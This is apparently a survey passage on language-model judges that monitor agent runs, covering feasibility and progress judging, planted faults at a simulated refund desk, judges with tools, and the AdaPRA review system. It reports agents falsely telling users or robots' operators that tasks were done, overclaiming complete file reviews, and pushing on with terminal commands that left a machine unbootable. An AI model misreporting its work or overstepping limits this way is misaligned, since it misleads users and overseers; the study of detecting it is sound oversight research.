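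### Completion is easier to judge than progress

The best judge was GPT-5.6-Sol, the most expensive of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at its highest reasoning setting. The table compares its macro-F1, in percent, with that of human reviewers who labelled the same runs without seeing the annotators' labels. The last column shows how well the reviewers and annotators agreed.

| Question | Best judge | People | Cohen's kappa between people |
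|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.0 | 98.4 | 0.987 |
| Feasibility | 61.9 | 91.6 | 0.847 |
| Progress | 74.7 | 94.1 | 0.869 |
| Completion | 94.3 | 97.6 | 0.940 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at identifying the target and recognising completion, but much worse than them on the other two questions. Its completion score doesn't depend only on the favourable scoring rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the judge correctly reported whether a subgoal had been completed by the end of the run. It was right for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for people.

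A completed subgoal usually leaves something the judge can compare with the subgoal, such as a file with the right name. When judging progress, the judge has to decide whether a partial change brought the agent closer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a code edit that adds a feature but also introduces a bug. A judge could reasonably answer "yes" because the feature now exists, or "no" because the code no longer works properly.

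They suspect that the judge did worse on progress and feasibility because these questions are more subjective. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, since people agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them. The instructions may explain some of the rest. The annotators had detailed rules, such as the one about checking finished work, but the published judge prompt calls for a yes or no and doesn't define progress or feasibility. Adding the annotators' definitions to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

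A second benchmark also suggests that steps are harder to judge than outcomes. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled every step of 278 computer-use runs as correct or wrong. The best judge of whole runs had an F1 of 77.9, close to a human expert's 82.2. The best judge of individual steps had an F1 of only 45.7 for detecting wrong steps. It found 43% of the wrong steps, and about half of the steps it flagged were actually wrong. These runs were unusually hard to judge, because Wan and colleagues kept the ones for which their own judge's verdict was uncertain.

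### Judges rarely notice that a subgoal is impossible

People marked the target as infeasible in 15.3% of cases. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and in 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Even if all its infeasible verdicts at the highest setting were correct, the judge would have caught only a third of the infeasible cases (5.1/15.3).

The published figures allow a closer estimate. Let t be the share of steps that both the judge and the people called infeasible. At the highest setting, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "infeasible" and the F1 for "feasible":

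0.619 = ½ × [2t / (0.153 + 0.051) + 2(0.796 + t) / (0.847 + 0.949)]

This gives t ≈ 0.032, so the judge caught about 0.032/0.153, or 21%, of the infeasible steps. The same calculation without reasoning gives 35%:

| Reasoning | Steps called infeasible | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | about 35% | about 5% | about 56% |
| Highest | 5.1% | about 21% | about 2% | about 63% |

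The estimates are approximate because the feasibility score leaves out the few steps where the judge named the wrong target. They still show that a "feasible" verdict is weak evidence, because this judge usually gives one even when the agent is stuck on something impossible. An "infeasible" verdict is more informative, but more than a third of those are wrong.

A subgoal can look impossible only because the agent has not yet found the option it needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a menu option in a submenu that the agent has not opened. Feasibility can also change during a run. Subgoals that were never feasible took up only about 6% of all steps, so more than half of the "infeasible" labels seem to belong to subgoals that were feasible at some other point. A single "infeasible" verdict is therefore a poor reason to abandon a run, even if it is correct.

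A high step count on a subgoal is a useful warning that an agent is in trouble, but it doesn't show why. Agents spent an average of 6.2 steps on subgoals they completed, 18.8 on subgoals that were never feasible, and 18.7 on feasible subgoals that they advanced but didn't finish. A developer therefore couldn't use the step count alone to decide whether the agent should try something else or give up.

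Persistence can also do damage. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) asked agents to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, an area of disk used as extra memory, on a disk that was far too small. After failing in the graphical interface, agents tried terminal commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. A judge that looks only for repetition could miss this, as it could the password reset in Magentic-One's tests.

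Shayegani and colleagues' own judge had the advantage of a note for each task about the behaviour to look for. It agreed with people on 93.75% of labels in a sample of 48 runs. Those labels recorded whether the agent pursued a goal blindly, so the result isn't directly comparable with OSWorld-Pro's. But it suggests that telling the judge about any limits the developer already knows, such as the disk size or the agent's permissions, could help.

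Agents can recognize some impossible tasks before they act. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed essential tools from 1,036 tasks and told agents to stop if a task was infeasible. GPT-5.5, the best of nine models working alone, continued on 23.5% of them. Models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they failed to stop as when they stopped. When one model planned and another carried out the plan, the best pair continued on only 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposed the missing tools because the planner had to work out what the task required. A check at the start can't detect an obstacle that appears later, such as a file that turns out to be missing.

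Their results may also explain why more reasoning made GPT-5.6-Sol worse at judging feasibility. Reasoning helped two mid-size Qwen3.5 models stop when they should, but it raised the share of tasks on which the largest one continued from 40.0% to 44.7%. With reasoning, that model tended to suggest outside tools when it should have stopped. A judge that reasons for longer may likewise think of more ways the agent could still achieve a subgoal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

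### Model size, reasoning effort and cost

The three versions of GPT-5.6, from most to least expensive, are Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI does not publish their sizes, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues use price as a rough guide to size. The scores below are macro-F1 in percent, and the mean also includes the target question. The cost is the average for judging one run, taken over the 305 tasks.

| Judge | Reasoning | Feasibility | Progress | Completion | Mean | Cost per run |
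|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | none | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 | $0.62 |
| Sol | low | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 78.4 | $0.63 |
| Sol | highest | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 | $0.82 |
| Terra | none | 65.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 77.2 | $0.31 |
| Terra | low | 66.0 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 | $0.32 |
| Terra | highest | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 | $0.51 |
| Luna | none | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 | $0.03 |
| Luna | low | 54.0 | 46.4 | 87.0 | 70.6 | $0.03 |
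| Luna | highest | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 | $0.05 |

A larger model helps most with judging progress, where Sol beats Luna by 22 points at the highest setting. On completion, the three models' scores are within 1.5 points. Luna's completion score is somewhat inflated, because it gets progress wrong more often and so has fewer steps scored for completion. But it reported the final status of 91.2% of subgoals correctly, only three points below Sol, at about a sixteenth of the cost. A developer who only wants to know which subgoals are done could reasonably use Luna.

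More reasoning mainly improves judgements of completion. Sol's completion score rises by 26.5 points between no reasoning and the highest setting, which accounts for most of the rise in its mean. Its progress score rises by 5.2 points and Terra's by 1.6, while Luna's falls slightly. All three models were worse at judging progress at the low setting than with reasoning turned off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the low setting cuts the model's reasoning short.

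These results qualify the earlier advice to use high reasoning effort, which was based on how often experts rejected a judge's error flags. Studies of judges that grade answers or proofs have also found mixed results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made small Qwen3 judges about 10 points more accurate. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades from 0.72 to 0.84, but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.84 while quadrupling its cost. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found almost no difference between low and default effort (96.4% and 96.5% accuracy). OSWorld-Pro shows that the effect can also differ between questions for the same model. A developer could ask about feasibility in a separate request with reasoning turned off,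 though Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test separate requests.

Extra reasoning adds only about a third to Sol's cost because most of the cost is for input. The judge reads about 145,000 tokens for an average run and writes about 12,000 at the highest reasoning setting, or 2,000 without reasoning. For a 55-step run, a live judge that reread the record so far after every step would process about 28 times as much input as one reading the finished record once. Rereading every ten steps would take about 2.7 times as much.

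### A judge that reads the whole run at once

Wang, Zhang and colleagues first used a separate request for every combination of step and subgoal, which takes about 500 requests for an average run just to identify the targeted subgoals. They then tried one request per step, each including a list of the subgoals targeted so far. In the final design, the judge reads the whole run and labels every step in a single request.

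Such a request can contain hundreds of screenshots and 500 MB of data. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted it. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the length of the context, so the results may not hold for other model families. When Sol judged new runs by 14 models, it ranked four Claude models above itself. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because Sol could still have understated the Claude models' lead.

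Putting every screenshot in one request may also make the judge less accurate. Wan and colleagues tested this with a small judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 123 runs whose outcome was clear from a single screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run to that one, the judge accepted more failed runs and its F1 fell from 68 to 61. Adding meaningless images of the same length did not lower its score, so the drop came from the competing content in the other screenshots. GPT-5.6 may be less affected, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not report accuracy by number of screenshots.

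As in AgentProcessBench, the judge's input also includes later steps, which probably helps it most in judging feasibility. If the agent finds a hidden menu option at step 30, the judge has that information when it labels step 20. StopLoss, by contrast, makes its forecasts during the run.

The fixed order of subgoals also restricts the judge. The prompt requires each step to continue the previous subgoal or move to the next, so the judge has no proper label for a step that repairs earlier work. A subgoal also counts as completed if any step completed it, so the total could include work that the agent later destroyed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) avoids both problems by checking the final state against about 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, but this check happens too late to help the agent during the run.

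Wang, Zhang and colleagues used their judge to compare agents and did not send the agents its verdicts. Even a correct verdict can be difficult to act on. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of a task but spent 59 steps along the way on irrelevant actions. A judge that reported no progress during those steps would have been right, and telling the agent so might have saved most of them. But if any subgoals were still unfinished then, stopping the run would have prevented the agent from completing the task.

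## Planted faults: measuring detection against false alarms

AgentProcessBench and OSWorld-Pro compare judges with human labels, which are expensive and open to disagreement. A researcher can avoid both problems by planting a fault in a sound run. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this with a simulated customer-support desk. Because every faulty run has a sound original, the experiment also shows how much of a judge's recall comes from flagging sound and faulty runs alike.

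### A support desk with known faults

The desk handles refund requests. A fixed script completes each request correctly in six steps. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy for the item, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer.

To create a faulty run, a program changes the script at one step and runs it again on a fresh copy of the desk, so the tool results match the changed actions. For example, a policy lookup fails if the script gives it an invented product code. The refund tool pays out even when nobody has checked eligibility, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund.

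The test set has 100 sound runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. With one prompt, it read only the request and the final reply, and judged the reply. With the other, it read every step and had to check each one against the desk's procedure. Both prompts included the full procedure and a list of the six kinds of fault.

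### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi scores each judge by its paired discrimination:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their sound originals flagged)

In one kind of fault, the script looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The reply-only judge flagged 17 of the 50 runs with this fault, a recall of 34%. But it also flagged 17 of the 50 sound originals, so Δ = 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. This result was likely because the fault doesn't change the reply, so the judge received the same text both times. The step-checking judge flagged all 50 faulty runs and none of the originals, so its Δ was 1.

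| Fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: Δ | Step-checking: recall | Step-checking: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | no | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
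| Stops before finishing | yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The judge had no way to detect missing eligibility checks. Its recall of 74% on them came from flagging refunds in general, since these faults occur only when a refund is due. It also flagged 23 of 34 sound refunds, but none of the 50 sound runs in which the agent declined an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request.

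### Results for five judges

Mohammadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B with the step-checking prompt, a majority vote over three answers from the 14B judge, and a program with eight fixed rules.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 14B, majority of three | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| 8B, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
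| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |

The reply-only judge's two percentages differ by 28 points, but its Δ is only 16. The faulty runs include a larger share of refunds, which this judge tends to flag whether or not they contain a fault. Δ compares each faulty run with its own original, which removes most of that effect. Δ also covers only the 251 faults whose originals were among the 100 sound runs, which is why the step-checking judge's Δ is slightly below its recall.

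The 8B judge has the highest recall but is useless as a detector because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Matched controls revealed a similar fault in another kind of judge. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether answers cited outdated technical standards. For the controls, they dated some questions to before the standard was replaced, when the same citation was correct. In a pilot, one 32-billion-parameter model flagged almost every old citation, regardless of the question's date.

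The 8B judge's other answers were somewhat informative. Among the faulty runs it flagged, it named the right step 75% of the time. Naming the same step every time would have been right for at most a third of the faults.

The step-checking 14B judge was better at locating faults than at classifying them. For the five fault types in which the script does something wrong, the judge identified the correct step every time it flagged a fault. But it chose the wrong type for 29% of the faults it found. For example, it usually classified the invented product code as a wrong tool. A message to the agent would therefore be safer if it cited the step and left out the fault type.

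Taking the majority of three answers tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The fixed rules cost almost nothing and caught every fault of four types, but none of the repeated lookups or invented promises. Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring the script's exact order of steps. It caught all the repeated lookups, but when a real agent worked at the desk, it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the other rules passed.

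### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

The two main judges differed in both their input and their instructions. To separate these effects, Mohammadi tested all four combinations on the same 14B model, this time including the original of every faulty run:

| Input | Instruction | Sound runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 | +0.46 |
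| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

A judge cannot detect faults that leave the reply unchanged unless it sees the agent's steps, whatever its instructions. When the judge saw the steps, its instructions affected how many of the less obvious faults it caught. When told to judge only the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 lookups with an invented product code and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. When told to check each step, it flagged all 50 of each. For faults that did change the reply, seeing the steps made no clear difference.

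This test also showed how unstable recall can be. It used the same model and reply-only prompt as before but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge's recall on faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76%, depending on the fault, to 20–26%. Its Δ was zero both times. A developer who tracked only recall might have concluded that the update had made the judge worse at finding these faults, although the judge couldn't find them before the update either.

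### Why the judge missed invented promises

In the faults that add a promise, the script follows the procedure correctly and then appends one of four false sentences to its reply. One is "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no step mentions a subscription. The step-checking judge went through all six steps of the run with this sentence and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure.

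The judge's instructions covered this fault. They required the reply to assert only what the tool results support, and they listed unsupported claims as a type of fault. The judge also seems to have considered the reply, since 39 of its 41 explanations for missed promises mention it, and at least 11 mention the false claim and accept it.

A likely reason is that the judge treated the reply as one more step to mark complete. The other faults are visible in a tool call or its result, but an invented promise appears only in the reply, with no evidence to support it. To catch it, the judge has to split the reply into separate claims and look for evidence of each one. Mohammadi did not test a prompt that asks for this.

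The 18% recall also depends heavily on the wording of the planted promise. The judge caught an invented 10-euro voucher in all eight runs, but caught the other three promises in only one of 42 runs. The voucher may have stood out because the procedure is strict about money. Four sentences are too few to give a reliable rate for invented claims in general.

### Other evidence on false claims of completion

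*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found the same weakness in larger models. The study covers 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench. Agents failed 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those they told the customer the work was done. Five judge models from 2024 and 2025 read a sample of the runs with five prompts. The best AUC for distinguishing these false successes from real ones was 0.64. A prompt telling the judge to go through the run turn by turn reached at most 0.59, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise the best result.

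Confident language seems to have misled the judges. They rated runs containing words such as "successfully" as more complete, whatever the outcome, and the best result came when Advani removed the agent's closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks. When each method flagged the riskiest 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the classifier relied on vocabulary specific to its domain, and its AUC fell to 0.67 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. A developer would need labelled runs from the agent's own domain to use such a classifier.

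Judges can do better when the claim is easy to compare with the evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally spot agents that claimed success without doing the work. In one case, an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but the tool call that sent it had no attachment.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models controlling robots often claimed success after failing. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra in 71%. The agents made most of their claims without looking at the scene again. A judge in a fresh conversation, given the final camera images that the agent had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims. For Codex it recognised 81%, even though the judge used the same model as the agent. The judge's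 percentages are recall, so they don't show how many true claims it would also reject.

Software can simplify the comparison further. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 recent models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A program worked out from the tool calls which files the agent had read, so the judge could compare that list with the report instead of searching the trajectory.

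This works only if the list is complete. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when it had only the texts of the old and new standards. It caught only one when it also had a faulty record that listed the old standard as still in force. When the record was presented as an unverified note, the model caught most of the citations it had missed, but false alarms returned. A judge that receives a summary of tool calls could likewise miss a fault that the summary leaves out, even if the evidence is elsewhere in its prompt.

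In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of three open-weight agents, and it beat the best language-model judge by an average of 0.086 AUC. When the classifier signalled a high risk, the system told the agent to check its report against its own record, which reduced misleading reports by 41% on average. Only the honesty of the reports improved, because the agents could not complete the tasks behind them as the user had asked.

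### Precision when faults are rare

Three-quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test were faulty. Faults should be much rarer in normal use, which lowers precision. If p is the share of faulty runs, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, precision is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, so p is 5%:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
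| Reply only | 31 of 50 | 314 of 950 | 9% |
| Checks every step, no false alarms | 43 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 100% |
| Checks every step, 3.6% false alarms | 43 of 50 | 34 of 950 | about 55% |

About ten of every eleven warnings from the reply-only judge would be false alarms. If each warning interrupted the agent, the judge would interrupt a third of all sound runs to catch 31 faulty ones.

The step-checking judge has two rows because 100 sound runs are too few to establish that it never raises false alarms. If its true false-alarm rate were 3.6%, it would have about a 2.5% chance of flagging none of them (0.964¹⁰⁰). The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0% to 3.6%, so precision could be between 55% and 100%. To show with the same confidence that precision is at least 90%, a developer would need about 735 sound runs with no false alarms, assuming recall stays at 86%.

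Even that calculation assumes that the sound runs resemble those in normal use, but all 100 came from the same script and varied little beyond the type of request. A real agent takes detours and repeats itself, which gives a judge more chances to raise false alarms.

### From scripted faults to real ones

Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5 14B work at the support desk itself. In 60 runs, the rules and a check of the outcome found 13 failures, all of them cases where the agent stopped too early. The advantage of checking every step was much less clear:

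| Judge | Failed runs flagged | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 11 of 13 | 18 of 47 |
| Checks every step | 6 of 13 | 4 of 47 |

The gap between the two rates is 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge. In the seven failures that the step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted early stops always ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request, which is easier to recognise. The results show that a high score on planted faults may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes, but with 13 failures and no matched originals, they don't establish which judge is better. The rules can't detect redundant lookups or invented claims, so some of the "other runs" may contain faults. All four of the "other runs" that the step-checking judge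 flagged repeat a call.

The experiment has other limits. Both models are small and date from 2024. The runs have about six steps, so the judge never has to connect distant parts of a long record. Each fault is a single edit, while a real mistake often causes others. The judge's prompt contained the exact procedure that defined the faults, and a developer can't always supply one. In 75 faulty runs, the reply stated the correct refund although the script had paid a different amount, which gave the step-checking judge an extra clue.

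*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes nine ways to damage a trajectory, such as swapping a tool, changing a tool's result or padding it with repeated steps. But it reports results only for judgements of text, from one 7-billion-parameter model with ten reference answers per language, so it adds no evidence on how well judges assess agents.

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The study planted faults in the records of research agents and tested newer judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The judge scored the original and the damaged version separately and succeeded only if the original got the higher score, so a tie counted as a failure. The best judges succeeded on 46% of reasoning faults, 55% of tool-use faults and 48% of faults in final reports. Using a newer model therefore doesn't guarantee a detection rate close to the almost perfect one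 at the support desk.

These judges also did better on reasoning faults when they scored individual steps instead of the whole trajectory. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24% to 55%. Scoring the whole trajectory worked better for faults that only the wider context reveals, such as work that drifts away from the question.

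## Judges that inspect files and run checks before deciding

A judge that sees only an agent's steps can miss faults in the files, databases or apps that those steps changed, just as a judge at Mohammadi's support desk that saw only the final reply missed faults in the steps behind it.

Some researchers therefore give the judge tools to open the agent's files, query the system the agent worked on, or run code. The judge then bases its verdict on the results as well as the transcript. Such a judge is itself an agent, because it chooses a check, reads the result and decides whether it needs another. In You and colleagues' notation, ŷ = J(x, C), the judge adds to the context C as it works.

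### A file that was never saved

Suppose a user asks an agent to export the third-quarter orders to `/work/orders.csv`. In this invented run, the agent uses a script that was already in the project:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls /work` | `export.py orders.db` |
| 2 | `python /work/export.py --quarter 3` | `Saved 1204 rows to orders.csv` |
| 3 | Tells the user that the orders are in `/work/orders.csv` | Run ends |

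A judge that reads only these steps could reasonably conclude that the agent succeeded. A more cautious judge could answer "cannot tell", but no amount of reasoning would reveal the fault. A judge with a terminal can find it with two commands:

```
$ ls /work/orders.csv
ls: cannot access '/work/orders.csv': No such file or directory

$ grep -n 'TemporaryDirectory\|chdir\|to_csv' /work/export.py
12:with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as folder:
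13:    os.chdir(folder)
19:    orders.to_csv("orders.csv")
```

The script saved the file in a temporary folder, which Python deleted when the script finished. The first command is enough to reach the verdict, and the second shows the cause. The judge also has to run its checks where the agent worked. If it ran `ls orders.csv` in a folder of its own, it would find no file whether or not the agent had saved one.

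### How well judges do with only a transcript

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 transcript-only judges with human experts on 1,302 runs by web agents. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, recognised 83% of the successful runs, but 30% of the runs it judged successful had failed. The models in the study are now old.

Some of these errors occurred because the judge trusted the agent. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter the user wanted, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run.

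Errors like this can change which agent looks better. The experts judged that GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of WebArena tasks and Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put the rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, which placed Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

Newer judges have done better on phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judges, pairing each of six judging methods with each of five models, on 931 runs across 68 Android apps. Their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge used Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots from the run.

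The researchers also ranked 24 pairings of agent and benchmark by success rate, first with human labels and then with each judge's verdicts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match, ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 across judges. Judges' errors moved some pairings by up to 13 places. A lenient judge can still rank agents well if it is about equally lenient with all of them. One such judge's success rates were off by 17 percentage points on average, but its rank correlation was 0.92.

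Even the 90.9% may be too high. The human annotators worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, which is much the same evidence the judges had. If a fault never appeared on the screen, the annotators and the judge could both miss it, and the judge's verdict would be counted as correct. Wang, Gu and colleagues did find runs that most methods misjudged because a setting changed without a visible sign, or because the final screen looked right although the task had failed. They suggest letting judges interact with the device to catch the second kind of error.

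### The same judge with and without tools

In *AJ-Bench* (April 2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues measured how much such access helps, using a benchmark of 516 finished runs on 155 tasks. For tasks with files, databases and office documents, they replayed the agent's actions on a separate copy of the system so the judge could inspect the results. The judge could read files, query a PostgreSQL database, or look through a presentation, text document or spreadsheet. For web-research tasks, it could open pages to check the agent's claims.

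The researchers tested two models both ways on every task. The scores are F1 for recognising success, averaged over seven sets of tasks:

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the best without tools | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points for both models. They lifted DeepSeek above the best transcript-only judge, but not GPT-5 mini.

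At least eight of the 13 models tested without tools scored lower than a judge that accepted everything would. Such a judge would have an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of cases that are successes. The published error rates imply that p is between 45% and 66%, depending on the task set, so the judge's average F1 would be about 67.

F1 also hides which errors the tools prevented. The same error rates show this for DeepSeek, in percent:

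| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs caught, without tools | With tools | Successful runs rejected, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 129 | 50 | 51 | 30 | 9 |
| Database | 100 | 30 | 43 | 11 | 6 |
| Presentations | 42 | 89 | 89 | 54 | 21 |
| Text documents | 24 | 61 | 72 | 25 | 17 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 67 | 81 | 28 | 21 |

The tools reduced false alarms in every set, but they didn't always help DeepSeek catch failures. On file tasks, it still accepted half of the failed runs. GPT-5 mini improved more on spreadsheets, catching 91% of failed runs, up from 63%. The office sets are small, so their figures are uncertain.

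The comparison may also overstate the value of tools. In Shi and colleagues' published example for file tasks, the record lists the agent's actions but not their results, so the tools may have helped partly by supplying information that a fuller transcript would have included.

A judge with tools can still misuse the evidence it gathers. Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of DeepSeek's errors on file tasks to misreading a tool's output and 37% to poor reasoning from correct evidence. In one case, an agent told to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder left one copy of each behind. The judge found the remaining copies and recognised the rule they broke, but accepted the run because the agent's interpretation seemed defensible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower on file tasks with tools (an F1 of 62.7) than without them (69.8).

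### AdaPRA: reviewing data-science agents as they work

*AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, October 2026) uses a judge with tools during the run and sends the judge's findings to the agent. The system supervises agents in machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website that ranks entrants by how well their models predict hidden data. The agent is Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, and the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent makes five attempts at each task and keeps its files between attempts.

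In one competition, the agent had to sort voice clips into 12 commands. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, so the agent's program labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". The transcript showed no error. The judge opened the predictions, found the same probabilities for every clip, and traced the problem to the path.

The judge starts with 19 criteria. The researchers wrote two by hand and derived the other 17 from 187 earlier attempts. A language model read the attempts, the files they left and how each ranked against others on the same task, then listed behaviours that might explain the ranking. A second model call grouped the strengths of the best attempts and the mistakes of the worst into the 17 criteria, such as whether the agent submits its best model or just its latest. During a run, the judge can add task-specific criteria, but only after writing and running a check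 for each one.

The judge reviews the work every 10 turns on easier tasks, every 20 on harder ones, and whenever the agent tries to finish. It writes short scripts, for example to recompute a reported score from saved predictions. It then estimates the probability p that the agent has met each criterion, and each criterion's importance i, from 0 to 1. Importance is low if the agent hasn't reached the relevant stage.

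The agent sees only the criteria with i ≥ 0.5 and p < 0.6. An earlier version of the system reported every criterion. Most had passed, and the agent's next action was similar whether or not the report contained a failure.

For the missing export in the earlier example, an issue in AdaPRA's format could look like this:

```
1. Output File Exists [Importance: 0.90 | Success: 0.05]
   Definition: whether the requested file is in the requested place
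   Problem: /work/orders.csv does not exist. export.py writes to a
     temporary folder and deletes it on exit.
   Suggested action: make export.py write to /work/orders.csv,
     rerun it, and confirm that the file is there.
```

Under a note above the list, the agent must respond to each issue in its next step, either by taking the suggested action or by explaining in one line why the issue does not apply yet. The agent can therefore postpone a suggestion, but the note doesn't include an option to say that the judge is wrong. If the agent fails the final review, it gets only one more round of work, so the judge can't keep rejecting it as Zhuo and Liu's coach did.

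### How much the reviews improved the results

The table shows the average percentile that the agent's best attempt reached on the competition leaderboards. The 38 easier tasks mostly used tabular data, while the 54 harder ones also included images, text, audio and molecules.

| Setup | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, files reset after each attempt | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| AdaPRA's harness, no judge | 60.8 | 25.5 |
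| With the judge, but unable to run code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| With the judge, but unable to change its criteria | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| Full AdaPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |

AdaPRA raised the agent's percentile by 24.5 points on easier tasks and 14.8 on harder ones. The judge contributed 8.2 points of the gain on easier tasks and 10.6 on harder ones. The rest came from the new harness, which added 16.3 and 4.2 points respectively.

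When the judge could read files but not run code, the score fell by 6.0 points on easier tasks and 4.3 on harder ones, though the drop on harder tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The ablation doesn't test a judge that sees only the transcript, since both versions could open the agent's files.

The advantage of running code mostly disappears when the user can't tell which of the five attempts is best. If the user takes the last one, full AdaPRA scores 62.9 on easier tasks and 30.2 on harder ones. With a judge that can't run code, the scores are 61.1 and 30.4, and with no judge, the harness scores 52.9 and 22.2. The reviews clearly helped, but most of their benefit may not have required running code.

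Some of the gain came from the judge doing part of the task itself. In a competition to tell icebergs from ships in radar images, the agent had trained two models. The judge calculated from their saved predictions that a 45/55 blend would cut the error from 0.303 to 0.241. The agent submitted the blend and reached the 52nd percentile, up from the 22nd in its previous attempt.

The agent fixed concrete faults more often than it changed its strategy. In a test on the harder tasks with fixed criteria, it resolved 83% of the problems with submission files within the same attempt, but only 16% of the complaints that it had tried too few types of model.

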